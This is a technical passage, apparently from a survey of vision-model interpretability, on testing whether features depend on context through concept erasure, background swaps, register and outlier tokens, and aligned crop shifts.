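Covering the hotspot tests whether a feature depends on it, and one can test a concept in the same way by removing everything in the image that shows it. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) first removed concepts from the models' internal representations, then from the images themselves. They studied CLIP, a ResNet18 and a VGG19. Each model produces an embedding, one vector that summarises the whole image, and a learned linear map converts the ResNet18 and VGG19 embeddings into CLIP's space. The vector for a concept such as "sea" is the average of CLIP's vectors for captions that mention it. The concept's *strength* in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and the concept's vector, after subtracting the average image embedding from the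 first and the average concept vector from the second, so it can be positive or negative.

One of their procedures erases concepts from an embedding z by finding the nearest vector r that has no component along them:

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept vectors, G is CᵀC, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse even when some concepts overlap completely. The target t contains zero for each concept to erase and the original value for every other concept. If the concept vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, erasing a single concept c reduces to r = z − (c · z)c. The procedure then passes r to the classifier. A *contrastive explanation* is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the predicted class.

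Canizales and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove several such sets of concepts from the photographs. It removed the sea and the freight from pictures of ships, antlers and wildlife from deer, drivers and parking from cars, and marsh and aquarium from frogs. It usually put a white background in their place, but in some ship pictures it replaced the sea with dirt or grass. Although erasing these concepts from the embedding had changed the predictions, 96 per cent of the edited images kept their original class. The concepts' strengths in the edited images' embeddings were still positive, and Canizales and colleagues conclude that the encoders may infer a concept from the rest of the image after its pixels have been removed.

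This result would be important for naming features, since a direction that stands for "sea" would respond to a ship on a white background. However, a positive strength is a weak criterion, because a strength that fell from 0.30 to 0.02 would meet it even though nearly all of the signal had come from the water. "Sea" and "ship" also appear in similar captions, so their vectors probably point in similar directions. If so, any picture of a ship would score above zero for "sea" because the concept vector is partly a ship vector, without the encoder having inferred any sea.

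The linear maps also add some doubt, at least for VGG19. When Canizales and colleagues converted that model's embeddings to CLIP's space and back, without editing the images, a separate measure of the strength of "wings" rose from 0.003 to 0.335. A stronger test would report how far each strength fell and compare the ship on white with another object on white, such as a frog. If "sea" remained much stronger for the ship, the ship must be contributing to it, unless the two concept vectors simply overlap.

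## Changing the background while keeping the object

Covering the background leaves the image mostly empty, and a feature may respond to the emptiness as well as to the loss of evidence. Replacing the background keeps the image complete. For example, a dog in a park can be moved to an office without changing the dog's pixels. Researchers can then compare a fitting scene with a misleading one, which they can't do by covering the background.

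Swapping the background changes only part of what surrounds a hotspot. If the hotspot is on the dog's ear, the rest of the dog stays in every version. The swap therefore tests only whether a feature depends on the scene. A feature that identifies an ear from the nearby eyes and muzzle could respond the same way in every version.

### Building the images

The procedure needs a photograph and an outline of the object, drawn by a person or a segmentation program.

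1. Cut the object out along its outline.
2. Choose new backgrounds: some where the object usually appears, some at random and some that suggest a different object.
3. If a new background contains an object of its own, remove it and fill the hole.
4. Paste the object in, with the same size and position every time.
5. Make two more images, one with the object on a blank field and one with the original background alone, again with the hole filled.
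6. Run all the images through the model and compare the results.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, combined eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background from COCO, a collection of photographs with objects outlined by people. Each background was a square crop in which one material, such as sea or grass, filled at least 90 per cent of the area and no labelled object appeared. Li scaled every object to 134 pixels along its longer side and centred it on a 224-pixel canvas. Each of the 100 cars appeared once on every kind of background, so differences in results between backgrounds can't come from differences between the cars.

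The table shows some of the results for 20 ImageNet classifiers. It gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same objects on a flat grey background.

| Object | On clouds | On sea | On building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −4.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Train | −1.8 | −3.8 | +1.3 |
| Dog | +0.2 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Whether a background makes recognition harder depends on the object. A building halves the classifiers' chances of recognizing some objects and makes no difference to others. None of the 64 combinations of object and background clearly raised accuracy above its level on grey, not even airplanes on clouds. Similarly, Davenport and Potter found that people name objects best with no background. A misleading background can also be common in photographs of the object. Buildings appear in 37 per cent of COCO's airplane photographs,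 although a terminal behind a runway looks different from a façade that fills the frame.

### What the first studies found

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) asked how much a network could learn from backgrounds alone. They trained separate copies of AlexNet, an early CNN, on whole ImageNet photographs, on objects cropped to their bounding boxes, and on photographs with the boxes blacked out. They then tested each network on all three kinds of image. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would be correct 0.1 per cent of the time.

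| Trained on | Tested on whole photographs | Tested on objects | Tested on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.2% | 50.7% | 3.8% |
| Objects | 33.4% | 60.8% | 1.4% |
| Backgrounds | 4.3% | 1.7% | 14.4% |

The 14.4 per cent score shows that ImageNet backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the missing object, but not that an ordinary network uses it. The network trained on whole photographs scored only 3.8 per cent on the same background images, though the black rectangles, which were not in its training images, may have lowered its score.

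Zhu and colleagues also tested people, using 127 broader classes. Given only the background, people named the object correctly 18.4 per cent of the time, compared with 41.7 per cent for the network. Given only the object, people did better than the network, at 81.3 per cent against 75.3 per cent. The background comparison is a little unfair to people, since the network had trained on 289,031 such images.

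The results for individual filters bear more directly on naming features. In the last convolutional layer, the object network had filters for objects and parts such as dog faces, while the background network had filters for outdoor scenes that accompany many classes, from jetties to space shuttles. The ordinary network had both kinds. If a filter responds to scenery, its hotspot and the cause of its response may both be in the background, in which case a name based on a crop would be correct.

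Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, changed the background without editing any images. They used photographs from 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on photographs from some of the locations. It misclassified 19.1 per cent of animals at those locations and 41.0 per cent at new ones. A classifier trained and tested on crops around the animals misclassified 8.1 per cent at familiar locations and 19.6 per cent at new ones.

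Cropping removed most of the scenery and more than halved the errors, but the error rate still more than doubled at a new location. Something besides the scenery probably contributed to this increase, perhaps the lighting or the type of camera. The two rates also come from photographs of different animals. Natural photographs rarely show the same animal in the same pose in two places.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, kept the scene and added an object to it. As they moved an elephant across a photograph of a living room, an object detector sometimes missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. The detector also stopped detecting cups and books elsewhere in the room.

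To measure this, they pasted objects at many positions in 29 images and compared the detector's boxes for the other objects before and after. The average overlap fell below one half in 20.6 per cent of positions, but in only 4.5 per cent when the new object covered none of the old ones. Most of the disruption therefore came from the new object covering old ones. Context may not explain all of the rest, because detectors delete boxes that overlap too much, so losing one box can bring back another that had been deleted.

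The design is still attractive for testing features. The seam runs around the added object, so the pixels at and near the hotspot can stay unchanged.

### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) turned the background swap into a standard test, ImageNet-9. The dataset contains ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, in eight versions. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-50 they trained on the nine classes, where random guessing gives 11 per cent.

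| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% |
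| Only-BG-T | Bounding box filled with tiled background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | Black bounding box | Unchanged | 34.0% |

The usual summary of these results is the *background gap*:

gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

The difference here is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points. The model also did better on black backgrounds than on random ones, so the random backgrounds both removed useful context and added misleading cues.

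Backgrounds that fit the object beat black ones by 5.8 points, whereas none of Li's backgrounds clearly beat grey. Training may matter here, since a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the model's finer classes or larger training set explained the smaller gap, but their tests showed that neither made much difference.

They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5 per cent of objects, at least one background made the model predict the background's class. This figure measures the worst case, because with enough backgrounds to choose from, one is likely to match the wrong class unusually well. The gap is a better guide to the effect of an ordinary change of background.

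### Separating the effect of the scene from the effect of the paste

Changing the background means editing the photograph, and the edit can itself affect the result. The gap between Original and Mixed-Rand is 20.7 points, but 6.4 of these already appear in Mixed-Same, where the object is pasted onto a background from another image of the same class and the background still suits it. Mixed-Same is therefore the basic control. It has the same kinds of cut edges and leftover pixels as a swap to a different class, so comparing the two mostly cancels their effects.

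The control has a weakness of its own. It replaces one particular scene with another, so the 6.4 points could come from damage done by the edit or from the loss of something specific, such as the sofa the dog was lying on. Li separated these possibilities by also pasting each object back onto its own photograph. On one set of photographs, this changed the number of correct answers by more than 8 in 800 for 6 of 20 classifiers, and Li left those six out of the main comparison. With both controls, one gets three differences:

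- original minus the object pasted back onto its own background, for the effect of pasting;
- own background minus another of the same kind, for the loss of that particular scene;
- same kind minus a different kind, for the type of scene.

*Cut-out edges* are the most obvious flaw. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that abrupt borders, unlike anything in the training photographs, caused some of their detectors' failures. Softening the edges or trimming a pixel off the outlines made little difference in Li's main experiment. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest way to assign the eight backgrounds to the eight objects. The other half scored about 6.5 points lower on that assignment than on the average over all combinations, and 6.2 points lower when the edges were softened. Edges could matter more to a single feature, especially an early one that responds to contours and has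 its hotspot near the outline.

The background-only images are flawed because they retain traces of the removed object. The ResNet-50 scored 55.8 per cent when a black silhouette replaced the object and 34.0 per cent when a black rectangle did. Some of that difference probably comes from the silhouette's shape, although the rectangle also hides more of the background. Even a rectangle reveals the object's size. A model trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23 per cent on the background-only images.

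Inpainting can put related content back into the hole, which is why Xiao and colleagues avoided learned methods. It can also leave traces of the object. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), a detector still found the erased object in 20 of 100 edited photographs, perhaps because of shadows. Excluding those 20 lowered the estimated reliance on context, averaged over 30 vision-language models, from 0.274 to 0.228. In the same paper's placebo test, inpainting a patch of background the size of the object shifted the log-odds of the answer by 0.32 to 0.41 in two models, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object.

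An object's scale can easily matter more than its background. In *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026), shrinking an object within its own scene increased the number of missed objects by an average of 106 per cent across five detectors, while enlarging it lowered the number slightly. If researchers shrink an object when they paste it into a new scene, they would wrongly attribute this effect to the new background.

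Lighting is harder to match. A dog photographed with a flash looks wrong when pasted into a sunset scene, and it casts no shadow there. The same-class control removes this problem only if the mismatch is equally bad in both groups, so the fitting and misleading backgrounds should be similar in brightness and colour.

*Other cues in the background* can activate the feature directly. If the new street contains a parked car, that car may make a wheel feature fire more strongly. Li excluded backgrounds with labelled objects, and Zlotnikov and colleagues screened theirs with a detector. But such backgrounds lack neighbouring objects, which are an important part of context for people.

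### Whether newer models depend less on backgrounds

ImageNet-9 has been in use long enough to show a trend, if we compare classifiers of the same type. Classifiers trained on only the nine broad classes tend to have a larger gap than those trained on all of ImageNet's classes, as with the two ResNet-50s, so the table also lists the type of classifier. The table's newer results come from *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) and *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which fits a linear classifier to the frozen class token of encoders trained on captioned images.

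| Model | Classifier | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2020) | Nine classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| ViT-B/16 trained with SigLIP's method (2026) | Nine classes | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | ImageNet classes | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B (2025) | ImageNet classes | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L (2025) | ImageNet classes | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
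| Two-stage model of Aniraj and colleagues (2025) | ImageNet classes | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 |

Accuracy on random backgrounds (Mixed-Rand) rises from 76.3 per cent for the ImageNet ResNet-50 to 90.2 per cent for the larger DINOv2, but the gap shrinks only from 6.0 to 5.3 points. It therefore makes up about a quarter of the ResNet-50's errors on Mixed-Rand and over half of the larger DINOv2's. Only the two-stage model, which Aniraj and colleagues designed to ignore backgrounds, has a much smaller gap. Its first stage picks out the object's patches, and its second stage receives only those.

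Accuracy has also improved on other measures. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a gain of 13 points over DINOv2 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects against unusual backgrounds and at unusual angles. Some of that gain could come from better handling of the angles. Among Li's classifiers, those with higher ImageNet accuracy lost less accuracy on the hardest assignment of backgrounds, but every classifier in the main comparison lost some.

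Object detectors still do badly when the background changes. When Zlotnikov and colleagues placed single objects on natural backgrounds, the number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 per cent, depending on the detector. Plain-coloured backgrounds raised it by only 13 per cent on average, but that test used a broader set of photographs.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, differ in how they respond to a missing background. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compared whole scenes with objects on a masked background. LLaVA named 62 per cent of objects in the scene and 71 per cent alone, while InternVL named 91 per cent in the scene and 76 per cent alone. The scene appears to hinder LLaVA and help InternVL, so a masked background can't serve as a neutral baseline for both.

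#### Backgrounds from image generators

Image generators can draw a new scene around an object, with matching light and shadows. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a generator the object's mask and has it repaint everything outside the mask four times, each time from a different written description, such as a misty lake at sunrise. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) generates the scene first and pastes the original object on top. Pasting keeps the object's pixels unchanged but again leaves a seam where the object meets the background.

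If the generator redraws the whole picture, it may alter the object. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 kinds of scene, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

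Agarwal and colleagues also checked which image regions each wrong answer relied on, and their count suggests less dependence on backgrounds than this result does. They attributed only 15.6 per cent of CLIP's errors on the edited images to the background, and 43.7 per cent to confusions between similar classes, such as two species of ape. A new scene might make similar animals harder to distinguish even if the model relies mainly on the animal. The editing model might also have blurred the details that distinguish them. One could separate these explanations by editing the image into a scene of the same kind as the original and measuring how much accuracy falls.

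### What a new background does inside the model

The results so far mostly concern the models' answers. Aniraj and colleagues have indirect evidence about what the patch tokens on an object contain. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite images of birds on land or water backgrounds. In training, 95 per cent of the backgrounds match the bird's habitat, while in the hardest test images the background doesn't match.

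Two classifiers used the bird's true outline to remove the background. One excluded the background patches from attention throughout. The other processed the whole image and discarded the background tokens at the end. On the hardest group of images, the first was 97.2 per cent correct and the second 84.0 per cent. Both classified the image using only tokens from the bird, so the second classifier's bird tokens had evidently picked up information about the background during processing. A feature with its hotspot on the bird could depend on this information, though we cannot tell from this comparison which features do.

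Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *CI-JEPA*, measured changes in a representation directly. Their starting point was I-JEPA, which trains a network to predict the representation of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. CI-JEPA adds the task of predicting how a given edit will change the representation. Dutta and colleagues covered the centre of each flower in a set of photographs, tinted the background or blurred it, and computed

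‖z_edited − z‖

the length of the difference between the representations after and before the edit. The average was 4.42 for covering the centre, 3.48 for the tint and 2.83 for the blur.

One would hope for this order in a flower classifier, but a tint that left the flower alone changed the representation almost 80 per cent as much as hiding the flower's centre. The comparison is hard to interpret because, as Dutta and colleagues point out, the edits differ in strength and area and may leave artefacts. A stronger tint or a smaller cover could reverse the order. They also didn't report the same distances for ordinary I-JEPA, so the extra training may not have affected these distances. Tinting and blurring keep the scene in place, so the experiment is closer to occlusion than to a background swap.

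A single distance also can't show which features changed. If 100 entries of the representation each change by 0.3, the distance is √(100 × 0.09) = 3. If one entry changes by 3 and the others stay the same, the distance is also 3. So the same distance could mean that no feature depends much on the background or that one feature depends heavily on it.

### Running a swap on one feature

The measurement for a single feature is its score before the threshold, at the grid position of the original hotspot. The object must stay in the same place, and the hotspot's patch should lie entirely inside the object's outline. If the patch crosses the outline, swapping the background also changes pixels inside the patch.

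Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, offer a good design for this comparison. They also used Waterbirds, and measured how far CLIP's score for the top class exceeded its score for the runner-up, which can reveal changes too small to alter the label. They made four composites of each bird and compared the effect of switching between land and water with the effect of switching to another background of the same type. When calculating uncertainty, they counted each bird as one observation, because four pictures of the same bird are not independent. Likewise, if a feature is tested on a few objects in hundreds of scenes, each object should count as one observation.

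Suppose two features both have hotspots on ducks' bills. The scores below are invented.

| Image | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph, on a lake | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Duck pasted back onto its own lake | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Duck on another lake | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Duck on a forest floor | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Duck on flat grey | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| The other lake without the duck | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The forest floor without the duck | 0.2 | 0.0 |

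Pasting alone lowers each feature by about half a point. Changing the background from a lake to a forest lowers A by another 0.2 and B by another 5.0, so only B depends much on the type of scene. Compared with a grey background, the lake raises B by 2 and the forest lowers it by 3.

The last two rows show that the scene changes how much the same duck contributes to B's score. Adding the duck raises the score by 9.0 − 1.0 = 8.0 on the lake and by 4.0 − 0.0 = 4.0 in the forest. The difference of 4.0 is an interaction, so B does not simply add the scene's contribution to the duck's. The crops for A and B could look identical, but "duck's bill" would be an incomplete label for B.

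Li's grid of objects and backgrounds extends this to many scenes at once. Write m(f,b) for the feature's average score with object f on background b. The interaction for one combination is

I(f,b) = m(f,b) − m(f,·) − m(·,b) + m(·,·)

where a dot means the average over all objects or all backgrounds. If the feature only adds up separate contributions, every I(f,b) is near zero. A large value at "duck on lake" means that this combination scores higher than ducks and lakes would lead one to expect.

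When the hotspot is in the background, the experimenter should keep the background and change the object. For the neuron that fires on grass near animals, one would keep the grass and replace the sheep with a car of about the same size. In at least some models, one can't reliably tell what background tokens contain from the background's pixels. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that background tokens carry information about how objects are arranged, even when the objects are in front of real photographs.

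Object swaps should also replace each object, one at a time. The "Despair" feature that Han and colleagues found on a bare floor needs both spilled pills and a frowning face. Removing either should stop it from activating, so a researcher who replaced only the pills could easily mistake it for a pill detector.

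## Keeping a patch's pixels fixed while its surroundings shift

Swapping an object's background requires outlining the object and leaves a seam along the outline. Vision transformers allow a finer test that needs no such editing. If a researcher crops a photograph along the borders of the model's patches, every patch inside the crop keeps the same pixels. Any change in a patch's token must then come from the removed surroundings or from the patch's new position in the grid.

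*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) identifies patch splitting and position encoding as two steps in a ViT that are affected by shifting the image. Moving the crop by whole patches keeps the cuts at the same places in the image, but each patch's position encoding still changes, which is the main difficulty in interpreting the test.

Unless the crops are aligned, a patch's pixels change along with its surroundings. In *A Patch is More Than a Token*, Wang and Ma (2026) ran the same patch through DINOv3 in 32 different crops. A simple geometric model fitted to 16 of the resulting tokens explained 71 to 80 per cent of the variation in the other 16, so the changes were systematic. But the crops also differed in scale and proportions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the variation came from the surroundings.

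### Tokens that stop describing their own patch

Some patch tokens carry so little information about their own patch that a crop of it would barely help explain them. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) identified these tokens by their large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had an output norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent exceeded 150. These *outlier tokens* became distinct around layer 15 of 40 and appeared mostly on plain background patches that looked like their neighbours.

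Darcet and colleagues then trained linear models to extract information from one token at a time.

| Information extracted from a single token | Ordinary patch token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Its position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Its own pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the photograph (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the photograph (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |
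| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

An outlier token on a patch of sky can therefore contain information about what kind of aircraft is in the picture, and less information than usual about the sky. Outlier tokens are slightly better than ordinary patch tokens for classifying ImageNet images, and much better for distinguishing types of cars or aircraft. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models learn which patches add little information and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. As a remedy, they tested adding *register tokens*, learned vectors that belong to no image region and that the model discards at the end. Models trained with registers no longer had outliers among their patch tokens.

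Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, showed that an outlier can be moved without changing the image. In a version of CLIP, they found fewer than ten neurons in one layer that were consistently very active wherever an outlier was about to appear. For a small set of such neurons, they copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen position and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier then appeared at the chosen position. They could also arrange several outliers in the shape of a heart.

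A feature that fires on outliers should move with them, so for the same photograph its hotspot could be on a wall in one run and on a ceiling in the next. Neither crop would show what the feature responds to. The stored information still matters to the model. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons instead of moving their activity, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. Moving the activity to an extra, untrained token preserved accuracy.

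Not every ViT has outliers. Darcet and colleagues saw them only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues also found no clear outliers in the small and base DINOv2 models, but they did find them in small models trained with labels or captions. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid in stages, the highest-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classifying the image (63.5 against 69.3 per cent), and their positions could be recovered from them perfectly. So a high norm is not a reliable sign of whole-image information in every architecture.

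Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, suggest instead that the model uses outliers mainly to hold information about texture and structure. They trained separate SAEs on outlier and register tokens and had a vision-language model describe the patches where each feature was most active. The outlier features more often seemed to represent texture and background, while the register features more often seemed to represent objects and other high-level content. But a caption for a patch describes its pixels, whatever else its token holds, so tokens on plain background will get labels about background. Naming any feature from its crop has the same problem. The team also mapped the activations into CLIP's space and found that the results agreed with the labels.

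Their choice of model is a bigger problem. They used the small DINOv2, where Darcet and Baxevanakis found no clear outliers, and selected the 2.37 per cent of tokens with the highest norms in layer 8. Their results may hold for those tokens but not for the outliers in larger models.

Registers do not make the remaining patch tokens local either. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, checked whether the patch token most similar to the class token, which summarises the image, lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 42.7 per cent of images for an ordinary ViT and 41.5 per cent for a ViT with registers. The figure for a ResNet was 68.4 per cent, using the average over the grid as the summary. Registers removed the high norms, but the background patches still resembled the summary of the whole image. A hotspot in a register model therefore may not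 show what caused the activation.

### Moving the frame by one patch

Ro and colleagues used aligned crops to measure how firmly each SAE feature stays attached to the same content. For CLIP-B/16, which has a 14 by 14 grid, the procedure is:

1. Resize the photograph to 240 by 240 pixels, one patch wider and taller than the model's input.
2. Take one 224-pixel crop from the top left corner and another from the bottom right.
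3. Run both crops through the model and keep only the 13 by 13 patches that they share.
4. Compute the feature's activation map over these patches for each crop, and divide each map by its total so that it sums to 1.
5. Calculate the *earth mover's distance* (EMD) between the two maps. This treats one map as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to rearrange them into the other, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance in grid squares.
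6. Repeat this for the five images that activate the feature most, then average the distances and divide by the diagonal of the shared grid.

The result is the *Contextual Dependency Score*, or CDS:

CDS = [1 / (k · D)] · Σ EMD(M₁ / ΣM₁, M₂ / ΣM₂), summed over k images

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two activation maps, k is 5, and D = (p − s)√2 for a grid p patches wide and a shift of s patches. For CLIP-B/16 with a shift of one patch, D is 13√2, or about 18.4.

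Suppose a feature is active on two shared patches, A and B, five grid squares apart. In one crop its activations are 8 on A and 2 on B, and in the other they are 2 and 8. After normalisation, the maps are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Turning one into the other means moving 0.6 of the activity five squares, and 0.6 × 5 = 3. Dividing 3 by 18.4 gives a score of 0.16 for this image. If the same shift happens in one more of the five images and nothing moves in the other three, the feature's CDS is about 0.07.

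Most features had low scores, but the distribution also had a few separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the main peak and the others in each of three CLIP models. The table shows how many features exceeded the threshold and how active this group was on ordinary and outlier tokens.

| Model | Threshold | High-score features | Share | Activation on ordinary tokens | Activation on outlier tokens |
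|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.14 | 7,247 of 24,576 | 29% | 1.66 | 83.45 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.20 | 4,881 of 32,768 | 15% | 2.69 | 171.55 |
| CLIP-L/14-336 | 0.13 | 10,445 of 32,768 | 32% | 8.94 | 173.65 |

The shares depend on the threshold chosen, but the association with outlier tokens is very strong. It also suggests why these features score highly. Ro and colleagues compared the class token's attention in the two crops. Depending on the model, the EMD was 4.4 to 5.4 grid squares for attention to outliers and 1.3 to 2.5 for attention to ordinary patches. Shifting the frame by one patch often seems to move the outliers, and the features that fire on them move too. In their supplement, Ro and colleagues report the same instability in DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2.

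A high CDS is therefore good evidence that a crop would mislead, since the feature's location changes while the pixels stay the same. But the score seems mainly to pick out features that fire on outliers. A feature that marks a patch of fur as an animal's forehead may depend just as much on the surrounding image and still score close to zero, because it stays on the forehead in both crops.

#### Removing each group of features

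To find out what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted one group's part of the SAE reconstruction from every patch token, then trained a linear classifier on the tokens' average. They did the same for segmentation, which requires a label for each pixel, but used the individual tokens.

| | Original | High-score features removed | Low-score features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, CLIP-B/16 | 74.82% | 75.54% | 64.86% |
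| ImageNet accuracy, CLIP-L/14 | 80.82% | 81.28% | 78.30% |
| ImageNet accuracy, CLIP-L/14-336 | 80.69% | 82.11% | 82.89% |
| Segmentation score, CLIP-B/16 | 25.87 | 26.02 | 11.65 |
| Segmentation score, CLIP-L/14 | 26.66 | 26.44 | 13.89 |
| Segmentation score, CLIP-L/14-336 | 24.89 | 24.00 | 15.48 |

The segmentation results fit the idea that low-score features carry local detail. Removing them lowered the segmentation score by 38 to 55 per cent, while removing the high-score features made little difference. However, the low-score group is at least twice as large as the high-score group in every model, and the comparison has no random group of the same size, so some of the drop could come from removing more features.

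The classification results are harder to interpret because removing the low-score features from CLIP-L/14-336 raised its accuracy from 80.69 to 82.89 per cent. Ro and colleagues suggest that whole-image features become more useful for classification in larger models or at higher resolution. They may be right, but removing the model's high-score features also helped, so perhaps the full set of features is just harder for a linear classifier to use. Unlike in the other two models, its low-score features are more active on outliers than on ordinary tokens, which makes the split between local and global features less clean. Each figure in the table is the best of five training runs on the validation set, so differences of half a point are too small to interpret.

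### What a low score can hide

A low CDS can miss a feature's dependence on context, because dividing each map by its total discards the strength of the activation. If a feature has activations of 10 and 5 on two patches in one crop, and 2 and 1 on the same patches in the other, both maps become (0.67, 0.33) and the distance is zero. The feature lost 80 per cent of its activation when the surroundings changed, but it gets the same score as a perfectly local feature. If the feature does not activate in one crop, its total is zero and the CDS is undefined. Reporting the change in total activation alongside the CDS would show these changes in strength.

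The shift also leaves almost all of the context in place. In CLIP-B/16, the two crops share 169 of their 196 patches, so only 14 per cent of each crop is new, all of it along two edges. In CLIP-L/14-336, only 8 per cent is new. An animal in the middle of the photograph keeps its eyes, ears and legs in both crops, along with most of the scene, so a forehead feature that depends on the eyes should stay the same. Ro and colleagues also tried shifts of up to six patches, but they used them to measure how the model's attention moves, not to score features.

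Position detectors also fall in the low-score group, even though their crops show nothing that causes them to fire. If a detector fires at a single grid position and the frame moves one patch down and one across, its activity moves √2 patches relative to the content. The score is then √2 / [(p − 1)√2], or 1/(p − 1). This gives 0.08 for CLIP-B/16, 0.07 for CLIP-L/14 and 0.04 for CLIP-L/14-336, all well below the thresholds.

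### Position as a rival explanation

Ro and colleagues acknowledge that their shift changes each patch's position as well as its context. How much the change in position matters depends on the model. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, trained linear models to predict a patch's coordinates from its output token. They used microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere, so a patch's content should reveal little about its position. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the predictions scored 0.12 for CLIP and 0.07 for a ViT trained with labels, but 0.76 to 0.86 for DINOv2 and 0.97 for DINOv3. Position is therefore a much more serious rival explanation in the DINO models than in the CLIP models that Ro and colleagues mainly studied.

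Position can matter in earlier layers even when the figure at the output is low. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on an early layer of four ViTs with learned position embeddings. In each ViT, they found about 20 features that together formed a coordinate system, most covering one or two rows or columns. Shuffling these features' values between patches of the same image, without changing any pixels, cut ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points in the three models that classify images. Cropping an image gives its patches new coordinates, so it can affect any later feature that uses them.

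Cropping also changes the position information in DINOv3 and other recent models that use *rotary* encoding, because it creates a new image border. Instead of adding a position vector to each patch, these models rotate the queries and keys in each attention layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. This makes attention depend on how far apart two patches are rather than where they are. But Mannes and colleagues found that rotary models derive absolute position from the edge of the image. A few layers in, a linear model could identify the row or column of patches at the border with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 14 to 56 per cent in the interior.

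Position is most likely to be mistaken for context in plain background. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, found that DINOv3 tokens from the left of one image tend to match tokens from the left of an unrelated image, typically where there is little content to match. The effect was much weaker in DINOv2. To reduce the effect, they ran an image of pure noise through the model, found the main directions in which its tokens varied, and removed those directions from the tokens of real images. One could do the same before comparing tokens from two crops.

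Using a noise image to correct for position would not remove every effect of position. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) describes a ViT's output as the sum of a content term, a position term, and a term for the interaction between the two. A noise image has hardly any content, so it can reveal the position term but not the interaction term.

### A halo around objects

Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, show how much position can change a conclusion. To test whether an object affects the tokens of the background beside it, they resized 900 photographs to 32 by 32 patches and took four aligned crops of 20 by 20 patches from each. Each crop removed 61 per cent of the image's patches, a much harsher test than a shift by one patch.

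For each patch p in a crop, they calculated the *crop-context instability* after each of the model's 12 blocks:

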